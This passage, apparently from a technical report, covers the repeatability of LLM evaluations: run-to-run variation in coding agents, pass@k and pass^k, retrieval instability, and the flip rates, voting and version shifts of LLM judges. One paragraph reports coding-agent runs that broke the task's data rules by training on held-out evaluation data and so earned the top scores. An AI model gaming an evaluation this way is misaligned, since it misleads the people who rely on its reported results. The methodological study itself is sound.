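A hosted model can change even if the name and version that customers see stay the same. For *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the versions of their coding agents and the names of the hosted models, but they could not record which build of a model answered each request. They note that providers can change builds, load and routing at any time.

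The team controls its prompt, the temperature, its own code, and the model version if the provider offers fixed ones. It can save the exact text sent to the model on every call, along with each tool result. If an answer changes between two runs, the team can compare the saved inputs to see whether the model received something different. If the inputs match up to the point where the answers first differ, the cause is sampling or the provider's service.

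Some APIs also return token probabilities. Fu and colleagues suggest that these could indicate, from a single answer, how easily rounding could change it, since rounding can only change the choice between nearly tied tokens. They have not tested how well this predicts changes in benchmark scores.

A team that needs exactly repeatable outputs can host an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, and choose the serving software itself. This only helps if the released application uses the same model, because otherwise the team would be testing a different product from the one it ships.

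### Why a reproducible answer can mislead

Suppose the electronics shop's assistant answers the headphones question correctly in 80% of attempts. If the team fixes a seed that happens to produce a correct answer, the case passes on every run. With a seed that produces a wrong answer, the same build would fail every time. Fixing the seed removes the variation from the test but not from the application, so one customer in five still gets the wrong answer.

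Fixing the seed doesn't make comparisons between builds fair either. Once a developer edits the prompt, the model calculates different probabilities, and the same random numbers can select different tokens. The new build's output is therefore a new random sample, just as it would be without a fixed seed.

Testing at temperature zero can be worse, because customers may be using the application at a different temperature. Bjarnason and colleagues tested DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, with their own simple agent program, nano-agent. The model solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0, but only 20.4% at zero. With Devstral-2, a larger coding model, the same change made almost no difference (63.5% and 63.8%), so a team can't apply a standard correction to scores measured at zero.

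Exact repetition still helps developers find the cause of a fault, because they can replay a failed answer and change one thing at a time. To estimate how often customers will encounter the fault, the team has to test under the same settings customers get and sample more than one answer.

### Ten runs of the same coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues' February 2026 study is the largest of these repeated tests. They combined three models with two agent programs, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, and ran each combination at its recommended temperature and at temperature zero. Each of the 12 configurations attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The tasks are real software faults, and unit tests determine whether the agent's repair works. The results therefore contain no noise from a judge model, whose scores can vary even at temperature zero.

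The table gives the mean success rate over ten runs and the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points.

| Model and agent program | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
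| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best of the ten runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. A developer who ran one configuration once before and once after a harmless edit could easily see a two-point gain that came only from run-to-run variation.

At temperature zero, the variation between runs didn't fall for any of the six combinations, and it rose for four of them. The increases could be chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. Still, a setting that removed most of the randomness would have produced a clear drop. Temperature zero did delay the point where attempts separated. With DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median first difference moved from token 5 to token 56, but nearly all of the attempt still came after that point.

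These agents solved fewer than two-thirds of the tasks, so their scores had more room to vary than those of an application that passes 95% of its cases. On the other hand, 500 tasks is a large suite. With 200 tasks of the same mixed difficulty, a standard deviation of 1.5 points would become

$$1.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{500}{200}} \approx 2.4$$

points, assuming that tasks succeed or fail independently.

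The electronics shop's assistant scored 92% on Monday and 88% on Thursday. If each of its 200 cases had a 90% chance of passing, two runs of the same build would differ by at least four points about one time in five. If instead 170 cases always passed, ten always failed and 20 passed half the time, the average would still be 90%, but a gap that large would occur only about 2% of the time. The team can't distinguish these situations from the pass rate alone, but it can by repeating the suite and keeping the result of every case.

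### Reading pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarise repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a case passes in $c$ of $m$ attempts, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

where $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts out of $m$. The suite's figure is the average over its cases.

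Suppose the headphones case passes in eight of ten attempts. Only two attempts failed, so any five must include a success, and pass@5 is 100%. Of the 252 ways to choose five attempts, 56 contain only successes, so pass^5, the chance that all five attempts pass, is 56/252, or 22%.

DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The agent's success rate must therefore vary widely between tasks, with some solved nearly every time and many almost never. On average, 37% of the tasks (52.9 minus 15.5) would have both successes and failures in a set of five attempts.

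The right measure for a gate depends on what happens to a failed attempt. A coding agent can try five times and keep a repair that passes the tests, so pass@5 is the chance that the user can receive a passing repair. A customer who asks about headphones gets only one answer. In that case, pass@1 is the chance that the answer is correct, and pass^5 is the chance that five customers with the same question all get a correct answer.

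Pass^k is also the natural measure for severe harms. An application that refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time would usually pass one of IMDA's hard gates, which allow no failures, if it were tested only once. Its chance of refusing every time over 20 attempts is only 36%.

### A deployed retrieval system, asked ten times

In a November 2026 study, *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li put 739 questions about product documentation to a commercially deployed assistant ten times each, which gave 7,390 answers. The assistant decides what to search for, how many searches to send at once and when to stop. The researchers kept the model, tools, documents and sampling settings the same throughout.

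Each question had one documentation page known to answer it. The assistant retrieved that page in 61.5% of attempts. It found the page at least once in ten attempts for 69.4% of the questions (pass@10 for retrieval) and in all ten for 50.9% (pass^10). A simple rule checked for the page, with no judge involved. Retrieval is an imperfect measure of correctness, since an answer can be right without that page or wrong with it.

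Most of this instability is not visible in the average hit rate. For 18.5% of the questions, or about 137, the assistant sometimes found the page and sometimes didn't. If those questions varied independently and the others were stable, the hit rate of a whole run would have a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points. A team watching only the average could conclude that retrieval hardly changes, while customers who ask one of those questions get different sources from one day to the next.

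To see whether the answers changed too, Gupta and colleagues used a model, apparently GPT-4o (from 2024), to check whether each pair of answers to the same question had the same meaning. It classified 8,092 of the 33,255 pairs, about 24%, as different. The researchers did not check these classifications against human labels, so the true share could be higher or lower.

BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, averaged 0.90 out of 1 for the same answers. A high score doesn't guarantee that two answers agree, because nearly identical sentences can contradict each other. In one pair, the assistant wrote that production sandboxes "cannot be reset" and then that they can be reset "with caution".

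The researchers then looked for the first step at which each differing pair had separated.

| First difference between the two attempts | Share of the 8,092 pairs |
|---|---|
| Retrieval: number, type or content of searches | 43.9% |
| Final answer, after matching retrieval | 18.0% |
| Intermediate reasoning | 17.0% |
| One attempt took extra steps | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collection | 5.9% |
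| Other | 3.0% |

The most common difference, found in 20.1% of the pairs, was the number of searches in the first round. When asked about usage reporting in one product, for example, the assistant sent four searches in one attempt and three in another. Gupta and colleagues suggest making such planning decisions depend only on the question, but they haven't tested whether that would help.

The table shows where attempts first differed but does not establish why their answers differed. The researchers excluded pairs with equivalent answers from this analysis, so the table cannot show how often attempts with different numbers of searches reach the same answer. If this is common, fixing the number of searches would help less than the 20.1% suggests. The boundaries between categories also depend on word-overlap thresholds that the researchers chose and did not vary.

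The 18% that differed only in the final answer are harder to prevent. The retrieval steps matched in those 1,454 pairs, but GPT-4o still found directly contradictory facts in 185 of them. Freezing the search results would not have prevented these contradictions.

### How many runs a comparison needs

In a September 2026 study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka examined how many repeats it takes to tell two coding agents apart. Their suite had one task, so each attempt was a run of the whole suite. The agent received a working program that predicts flight delays and had to improve it. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agent never saw.

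The researchers tested several agents and models in 584 runs, including 52 runs of each of six agent-model pairings. The average scores of those six pairings differed by at most 0.0095, while scores from repeated runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107. Scoring noise explains almost none of the variation between repeated runs, because the hidden test set was large enough to keep the standard error of a score near 0.0005.

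Small comparisons were unreliable as a result. When two pairings on the same model had three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws. The researchers estimated how many runs of each side would give an 80% chance of detecting the differences they had observed:

| Comparison | Difference in average score | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 against the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0091 | 21 |
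| Two agents on GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Two agents on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.0053 | 66 |
| Two agents on GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

The comparisons between agents use the widest gap observed on each model, chosen after the data were collected. The researchers acknowledge that this choice is favorable and that a real comparison might need more data. A team planning its own comparison should start from the smallest difference that would change its decision.

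These counts don't apply directly to a release suite, where averaging over many cases removes some of the noise. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, with 500 tasks and typical variation, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and a one-point improvement about 36. Maiorano's pipeline does only one run per build.

Finding one good result takes fewer attempts than ranking two agents. Rejecting any of three attempts that broke the rules, then choosing the best of the rest on a separate evaluation set, raised the typical score by 0.0081. Switching to the larger model raised it only slightly more.

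In ten of the 312 runs, the agent's program broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. These runs had to be rejected first because they included the seven highest scores. At a rate of about 3%, such rule-breaking would be absent from a single run 97% of the time and from a set of ten runs 72% of the time.

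## What happens when the same judge scores the same answers again

A judge can score the same answer differently when nothing else has changed, unlike the unit tests that scored Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agents. To measure how much this adds to the variation in a pass rate, researchers save a set of answers and have the same judge score them repeatedly with the same instructions. The electronics shop could do this by keeping Monday's 200 replies and scoring them again on Tuesday.

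The usual measure of a judge's consistency is the flip rate, the share of repeated verdicts on one item that differ from the most common verdict. If the judge passes a reply in eight of ten scorings, the flip rate for that reply is 20%, whether or not it deserved to pass.

### Fifty verdicts on each pair of answers

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini (from 2024) and GPT-4.1-mini (from 2025), judge pairs of answers to 29 tasks. The tasks ranged from coding and mathematics to ethics and role-play. Each model judged every pair 50 times at temperature 1, picking the better answer or declaring a tie.

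The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but few tasks were near that average. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and about a third of the tasks never flipped. Each judge had eight tasks (28%) with a flip rate above 20%. The highest was 56%. Random choices among the judge's three possible verdicts would give a flip rate approaching 67%, so 56% is still better than chance, although Yagubyan calls it worse than a fair coin.

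Yagubyan deliberately made the tasks difficult to judge by choosing pairs of answers of similar quality. When the judges scored the answers separately, one side averaged 9.3 out of 10 and the other 9.4. A suite with many clearly good or bad answers should produce fewer flips.

The order of the two answers also changed at random between trials, so a judge that reacts to order would flip even if it always gave the same verdict on the same text. Yagubyan found signs that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer. At temperature zero, the mean flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and batching at the provider, but order could account for some of them if the shuffling continued in those trials.

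Yagubyan tested how many votes give a stable verdict by drawing smaller samples from the 50 verdicts and comparing each sample's majority with the majority of all 50, which served as the reference. A single verdict matched the reference 86.6% of the time. Three votes raised this to about 90%, and 11 were needed to reach 95%. For the 15 least stable tasks, 15 votes were needed for 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. Matching the reference doesn't make a verdict correct, because the reference is the judge's own majority.

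### Four judges at temperature zero

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested larger judges at temperature zero and on fixed model versions, the settings that teams usually choose for repeatability. The main judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Ten language models answered the prompts once, and the judges scored those saved answers ten times.

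On two of the benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge compares each model's answer with one from a fixed reference model. Ayyagari defines the flip rate differently, as the share of all pairs of runs whose verdicts on an item differ.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
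| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, about 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed. Half of these comparisons split seven to three or closer, so most were not the result of a single stray verdict. The other judges had similar rates of disagreement (34% to 40%) on the comparisons where their verdicts varied, but the judges differed in how often their verdicts varied at all.

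Haiku's near-perfect record may be partly due to caching, in which a provider stores an earlier response and returns it without running the model again. Ayyagari did not switch caching off. A full cache would have produced no flips, but a partial one could have hidden some, perhaps more for one judge than another. All four judges ran on Google Cloud, so the differences between them may not carry over to other providers. A team that measures its own judge should disable caching first.

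In an early trial that asked for verdicts in free text, about 24% of Gemini's responses hit the length limit before giving a readable verdict. Requiring structured output with a separate verdict field almost eliminated the problem. Ayyagari had set Gemini's reasoning budget to the minimum, which may have caused the overlong responses. In a release pipeline that counts missing verdicts as failures, this problem would look like a drop in quality.

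Gemini's flips had little effect on its overall ranking of the ten models. The top model was the same in every run, as were the members of the top three and top five. Lower down, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% on AlpacaEval 2, and they swapped places in four of the ten runs. The Sonnet judges' rankings were less stable. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs.

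Ayyagari then asked how much of the uncertainty between neighbouring ranks came from the judge and how much from the limited set of prompts. Ayyagari drew 20,000 random sets of prompts from the existing ones and counted how often the higher-ranked model stayed ahead. If it stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the draws, the two models were treated as indistinguishable.

When Gemini judged Arena-Hard, six of the nine neighbouring pairs in the ranking were indistinguishable, and there were still six after the judge's noise was removed from the calculation. Across all seven combinations of judge and benchmark, judge noise made only one additional pair indistinguishable. A perfectly repeatable judge would therefore have left nearly as many ranks unresolved, and a team in that position would gain more from writing new test cases than from re-scoring the old ones.

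### Why published flip rates differ so much

Other studies report rates well outside this range. In *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), three open-weight judges each scored the same material three times with random sampling. The most repeatable, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of the conversations from MT-Bench. In *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), GPT-OSS-120B scored answers to 9,045 factual questions five times at temperature 0.7. Between 86% and 90% of the answers received the same score every time, depending on which model had written them.

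Much of the difference comes from the definition. Suppose a judge passes the headphones reply in eight scorings and fails it in two:

| Definition | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that differ from the most common one | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Pairs of runs that disagree | 8 × 2 = 16 of 45 | 36% |
| Items that change at least once | 1 of 1 | 100% |

Yagubyan used the first definition and Ayyagari the second. Under the first, Gemini's 4.94% on Arena-Hard would be between 2.5% and 4.4%, if its inconsistent verdicts split two ways. Haldar and Hockenmaier's 61.3% is based on the third definition, which is the strictest. Even if every item had a flip rate of 13.6%, three verdicts would all agree only about 65% of the time. The third rate also rises with the number of repeats, because each repeat gives an item's verdict another chance to change.

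How much scores vary between repeats also depends on the judge, as the range from Haiku to Sonnet 4.5 suggests, and on the judge's temperature. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges mark school essays three times each at temperature 0.7 and compared this with marking at temperature zero. Temperature accounted for from 38% to all of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge.

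Any judge will also look more repeatable when a test suite includes many answers that are easy to score. In *ListQA*, 39% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers scored zero, and many of these were presumably bad enough to score zero every time. The score changed at least once on 13.7% of all its answers. If none of those changes involved the zeros, the score changed on about 23% of the remaining answers.

A verdict can change more easily when the scale has more grades. A pass/fail verdict changes only when the judge's assessment crosses one threshold, but a score on a ten-point scale can move from 8 to 9 after a small change in the assessment. Yagubyan's judges also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, and repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. That is larger than the average gap between the two answers in a pair (0.19 points for one judge and 0.36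 for the other). If a pipeline counts 8 or above as a pass, an answer that scores around 8 will often flip between pass and fail, while one that scores around 5 almost never will.

A team can measure its own judge's flip rate by re-scoring saved answers from its own suite, which needs no human labels and no new runs of the application. The rates reported in these studies can't be substituted for that measurement.

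### Single verdicts flip while the average holds

The studies that found unstable verdicts on individual answers also found steady averages. In *ListQA*, 10% to 14% of the answers changed score at least once, but a model's average score never varied by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *MÖVE*'s ten repeats with GPT-4o mini at temperature zero, scores for a single item typically varied by about 0.05, but the 95% confidence intervals for the averages over 200 items were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. Yorke (2026) re-ran GPT-4.1 on 500 prompts in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, and the outcome changed on 21.2% of them while the total moved by about one point.

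The averages stay about the same because most of the changed verdicts cancel out. Suppose the shop's judge is about as repeatable as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so that 5% of its verdicts change from one scoring to the next. On 200 saved replies, that is ten changes. Since the two scorings differ only by chance, each change is as likely to go from fail to pass as from pass to fail. If six go one way and four the other, the pass rate moves by two cases, or one percentage point.

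The typical net movement is the square root of the number of changes. Ten changes move the total by about 3.2 cases, or 1.6 points. If a share $f$ of $N$ verdicts changes, the pass rate typically moves by

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{N}}$$

With 2,000 replies and the same judge, 100 verdicts would change, but the pass rate would move by only about half a point.

The team can also check which way the verdicts changed. If nine of the ten changed verdicts had gone from pass to fail, chance would be a poor explanation, because random changes produce a split at least that lopsided only about 2% of the time. The team should then look for something that changed in the judge, such as an update by its provider.

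Single verdicts have no such protection. Suppose the shop's suite has 50 safety cases and the assistant handles all of them acceptably. The judge reliably passes 46 of the replies, but it fails each of the other four in 10% of scorings. A gate that blocks the build on any judged failure would stop it with probability

$$1 - 0.9^4 = 0.34$$

A gate that requires an average of 95% allows two failures and would falsely block the same build on only 0.4% of runs. With this judge, switching to the single-failure rule would raise that rate to one run in three.

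A gate on an average score is therefore less vulnerable to the judge's noise, but it can't replace IMDA's hard gates for severe harms, because one dangerous reply among 50 still leaves a score of 98%. A rule-based check can safely block a build on a single case if ordinary code can detect the harm. When only a judge can detect it, it is better to have someone read any reply that fails before the build goes out.

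Re-scoring only the failures saves work, but it lets more bad answers pass. Suppose the judge fails a harmful reply in 70% of scorings. The reply has a 30% chance of passing the first time. If the pipeline allows two retries and accepts any pass, the chance rises to $1 - 0.7^3$, or 66%.

### What a majority vote can fix

Taking the majority of several verdicts is a fairer use of repetition. Suppose every case has two possible verdicts and a single scoring gives the less common one 13.6% of the time, as in Yagubyan's tests. Three votes go wrong when two or all three of them do:

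$$3(0.136)^2(0.864) + (0.136)^3 \approx 0.050$$

Three votes should therefore cut the error rate from 13.6% to about 5%, and 11 votes should cut it to 0.2%. In Yagubyan's data, the gains were much smaller, with about 10% of verdicts still wrong after three votes and 5% after 11.

The calculation is too optimistic because it gives every case the same chance of flipping. A few cases cause most of the flips, and voting helps least on those. The table compares three ways of reaching the same 13.6% average. The second uses the average flip rates that Yagubyan reports for the 14 more stable tasks and the 15 less stable ones.

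| How the flips are distributed | Error with one vote | Three votes | 11 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case flips 13.6% of the time | 13.6% | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| 14 tasks flip 2.9% of the time, 15 flip 23.6% | 13.6% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| 70% of cases never flip, 30% flip 45.3% | 13.6% | 12.9% | 11.3% |

In the last row, voting barely helps. The stable cases get the same verdict without it, and on the others the judge is so close to an even split that three votes are little better than one. Yagubyan's observed figures fall between the second and third rows.

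Repeated scoring is more useful for cases where the judge gives inconsistent verdicts. Yagubyan suggests a first round of five to ten verdicts per case, followed by 20 to 50 for the borderline ones. If the verdicts are still split after 20, the instructions may not cover the case, or the reply may be partly right. A person can settle either question faster than collecting another 30 verdicts would.

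Changing the number of votes can also shift the pass rate by itself. Suppose the judge passes each of 20 borderline replies 60% of the time. With one vote per reply, about 12 pass. With 11 votes, a majority are passes about 75% of the time, so about 15 replies pass. In a suite of 200 replies, those three extra passes raise the pass rate by 1.5 points. A team that compares two builds should therefore use the same number of votes for both.

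So far "wrong" has meant different from the judge's own usual verdict. Voting helps even less when "wrong" means different from the human verdict. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had judges vote repeatedly on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead them. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, agreed with the human labels on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

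The larger judges had the same problem as the tiny Qwen3-1.7B, but to a lesser degree. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly an error in one vote predicted an error in another vote on the same pair, on a scale where 0 means the votes are independent and 1 means they are always right or wrong together. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for judges from the company MiniMax.

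Their correction lets each item have its own probability $q$ of a correct verdict, drawn from a beta distribution:

$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

Here $p$ is the judge's accuracy with one vote and $\rho$ is the correlation. When $\rho$ is close to 1, $s$ is close to 0 and $q$ is near 0 or 1 for nearly every item, so the judge gets each of those items almost always right or almost always wrong. On LLMBar, the median gap between predicted and observed accuracy was 7.8 percentage points with the formula for independent votes and 0.8 points with the corrected formula. For a judge with a 13.6% error rate and a correlation of 0.7, the corrected formula predicts that three votes would reduce the error only to 13.1%.

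Haldar and Hockenmaier found somewhat larger gains when their judges checked whether summaries were faithful to the source. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy (averaged over faithful and unfaithful summaries) by 1.2 to 2.5 points. They also conclude that judges are less accurate at temperature zero, which switches off random sampling. But the losses were 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than one standard deviation between ordinary runs, so they are weak grounds for avoiding that setting.

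Averaging more scores does not remove an error that the judge makes every time. Sunkavalli's judges marked 977 Portuguese-language essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Across the 12 judges, repeated marks for the same essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points, and averaging three marks would reduce that to 25. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the essays 189 points below the human scores on average, and repeating its marks would only measure that gap more precisely.

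A judge can give very repeatable scores and still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature zero with caching off. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 out of 1 for agreement with themselves, yet both strongly favoured answers in one position. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position equally often. Qwen 3 8B was 19 percentage points away from an even split, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points away. Swapping the answers would expose this preference, whereas repeating the question in the same order would mostly reproduce it.

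## What happens when the judge or its instructions change

A pipeline that runs for months rarely keeps the same judge. Providers update and retire models, and teams rewrite the instructions when they disagree with a verdict. Suppose the electronics shop adds a rule that a reply declining a return must also suggest an alternative, such as a repair. "Sorry, the 14-day window has closed" now fails, along with 11 similar replies, and task success drops from 92% to 86% even though the assistant hasn't changed. The two figures measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether the assistant got worse.

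The team could have predicted that drop. Rewordings that seem harmless, and updates by the provider, can also move scores.

### Comparing a new setup with an unchanged repeat

A team can test a change by scoring the same saved replies under the old and new setups and counting the verdicts that differ. Some verdicts also differ between runs of the same setup, so the count needs a baseline. In the October 2026 study, Yorke measured this baseline by repeating every setup unchanged.

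Yorke used a fixed version of GPT-4.1 (from 2025) at temperature zero to judge two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, on their saved answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts. The default instructions told the judge to write its own answer, explain its reasoning and then name a winner or a tie. Yorke tested three changes to these instructions, separately and in combination: putting accuracy first, asking only for the verdict label, and describing the task as coding assistance.

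| Change to the instructions | Outcomes that differ from the default | Expected from repeats alone | Excess | Change in total score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 21.2% | – | about 1 either way |
| Coding description | 23.3% | 19.5% | 3.8 points | +0.47 |
| Accuracy first | 26.9% | 20.2% | 6.7 points | −0.49 |
| Label only | 41.6% | 13.4% | 28.2 points | −4.09 |

The third column is the average of the two setups' own repeat rates. Without it, the coding description would appear to change nearly a quarter of the outcomes, when most of those changes are noise.

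Asking for a label alone had a much larger effect, mainly because ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of outcomes. That version also dropped the instruction to write an answer first, so the missing explanation may not be the only cause. On a repeat, 5.6% of its verdicts changed, a smaller share than with the default, but the study had no human labels to show whether its verdicts were more accurate.

The total score can stay almost the same when the judge changes, even if many individual outcomes change. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash in an earlier round of tests, the total moved by only 0.18 points, but 38.3% of the outcomes changed, 19 percentage points more than in a repeat of the default. A gate on the average would hardly have been affected, but a developer would have seen a very different list of newly failed cases.

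One of the disputed outcomes could be checked by running the code. GPT-4.1 had given a decisive win to a program that failed all three worked examples in the prompt, over one that passed all three. Gemini chose the working program, and so did GPT-4.1 under the accuracy-first instructions. But GPT-4.1 also reversed its verdict when Yorke repeated the default setup, so even this case doesn't show that the new instructions fixed the error.

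### Rewording a safety or accuracy prompt

Averages are less stable when a new prompt pushes verdicts in one direction. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score saved answers from six models to 400 harmful requests, using each of 12 prompts with the same definition of harm. The judge classified between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful, depending on the prompt. Rewording a prompt while keeping its structure and the kind of role it gave the judge moved the figure by up to 20.1 percentage points, far more than random flips would over 400 answers.

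GPT-4.1's answers were less contentious, and its harmful rate ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%, which corresponds to a safety pass rate between 96.8% and 94.8%. A gate with a 95% threshold, like Maiorano's, would still have accepted the model under most of the prompts and blocked it under at least four.

Nearly all the large disagreements came from copyright requests, where the measured rate moved by up to 39.6 points. In the other categories, it moved by 5.4 points or less. Zhang suggests that answers such as paraphrases of copyrighted text are open to interpretation. If so, a team could reduce the variation by writing a rule for those cases. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which of the 12 prompts was closest to the truth.

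Judging is easier when the judge is given the correct answer. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) reports a test in which ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, checked 600 answers to difficult exam questions against a key. Accuracy averaged 96.5% over 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort. Lowering the reasoning effort made no meaningful difference, so a team paying for thousands of verdicts could save money by lowering it.

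The share of errors that were false passes did fall, from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. An error rate of 3.5% means 21 errors in 600 answers. If 17 are false passes and four are false failures, the pass rate is 2.2 points too high. If 11 are false passes and 10 are false failures, it is nearly right. Moving to the detailed prompt could therefore lower a build's measured pass rate by two points even though the judge is just as accurate. The accuracy figure is probably too high, because most of the labels used to grade the judges came from the judges' own consensus.

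### When a new version replaces the old one

A newer judge can be more lenient than the one it replaces, though teams often expect it to be stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this in October 2026 with three pairs of open-weight models and a frozen collection of machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 looked stricter than Gemma 3 on a small constructed set, but the difference was smaller on the wider collection and could have been due to chance.

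After the third replacement, from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It could still read them, since its explanations were specific to each proposal and, when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. The failure was in converting that assessment into a score. Paraphrasing the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, and the problem did not occur when the same model judged a set of code reviews.

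In a release pipeline, a judge like this would pass at least 93% of answers if its most common score were at or above the pass mark, and fail at least 93% if it were below. Either result could be mistaken for evidence about the application's quality.

The swap also changed 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, but rerunning the same version changed about 45% on average, so the replacement added only 14 percentage points. The Gemma replacement added 35 points, the most of the three, although its average score had barely moved.

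Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for an answer $x$ as

$$s(x) = g\big(w \cdot z(x) + b\big)$$

where $z(x)$ is the judge's assessment of the answer on each criterion, $w$ is the weight of each criterion, $b$ is a general leniency or strictness, and $g$ converts the result into the reported score. An update can change any of these, and each change needs a different response.

| What changed | What the team sees | What to do |
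|---|---|---|
| Leniency, $b$ | Scores shift but answers keep their order | Recalibrate the scores |
| Weights, $w$ | Answers change places | Re-score old results with the new judge, or keep the old judge |
| Conversion, $g$ | Scores pile up on one value | Do not use the new judge |

To find out how a new judge's scoring differs, researchers have proposed making about 200 scoring calls on an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers and their human labels. They reject the new judge if more than half its scores are identical or if it barely separates good answers from bad ones. They then check whether the order of the answers has changed more than it does between repeated runs. If neither problem appears but more than 10% of the answers cross the pass mark, they recalibrate.

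The researchers chose these limits after seeing some of the data, then applied them unchanged to a move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The new judge was stricter, 12.5% of the anchors changed verdict, and the rule called for recalibration. In the wider collection, 33% changed verdict, so the anchors revealed the problem but greatly understated its size. Recalibrating on the anchors cut the 33% to 19%, which is still a lot of changed verdicts.

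### Eight judges, unreadable verdicts and juries

A newer or larger judge isn't reliably more accurate. In their July 2026 audit, Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7, on four sets of human-labelled answers. On LLMBar, the set designed to mislead judges, Qwen3's accuracy rose from 46.3% at 1.7 billion parameters to 61.7% at 4 billion and 67.8% at 32 billion. On PandaLM, a broader set, the smallest Qwen3 scored 77.9% and the largest 76.9%. No MiniMax release was reliably more accurate than the one before it on any set.

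The better judges were still sensitive to the order of the answers, but less so. Swapping the two answers changed 32% of verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 and 14.7% from MiniMax-M2.7. If a pipeline always puts the old build's answer first, changing the judge could therefore change which build benefits from the order.

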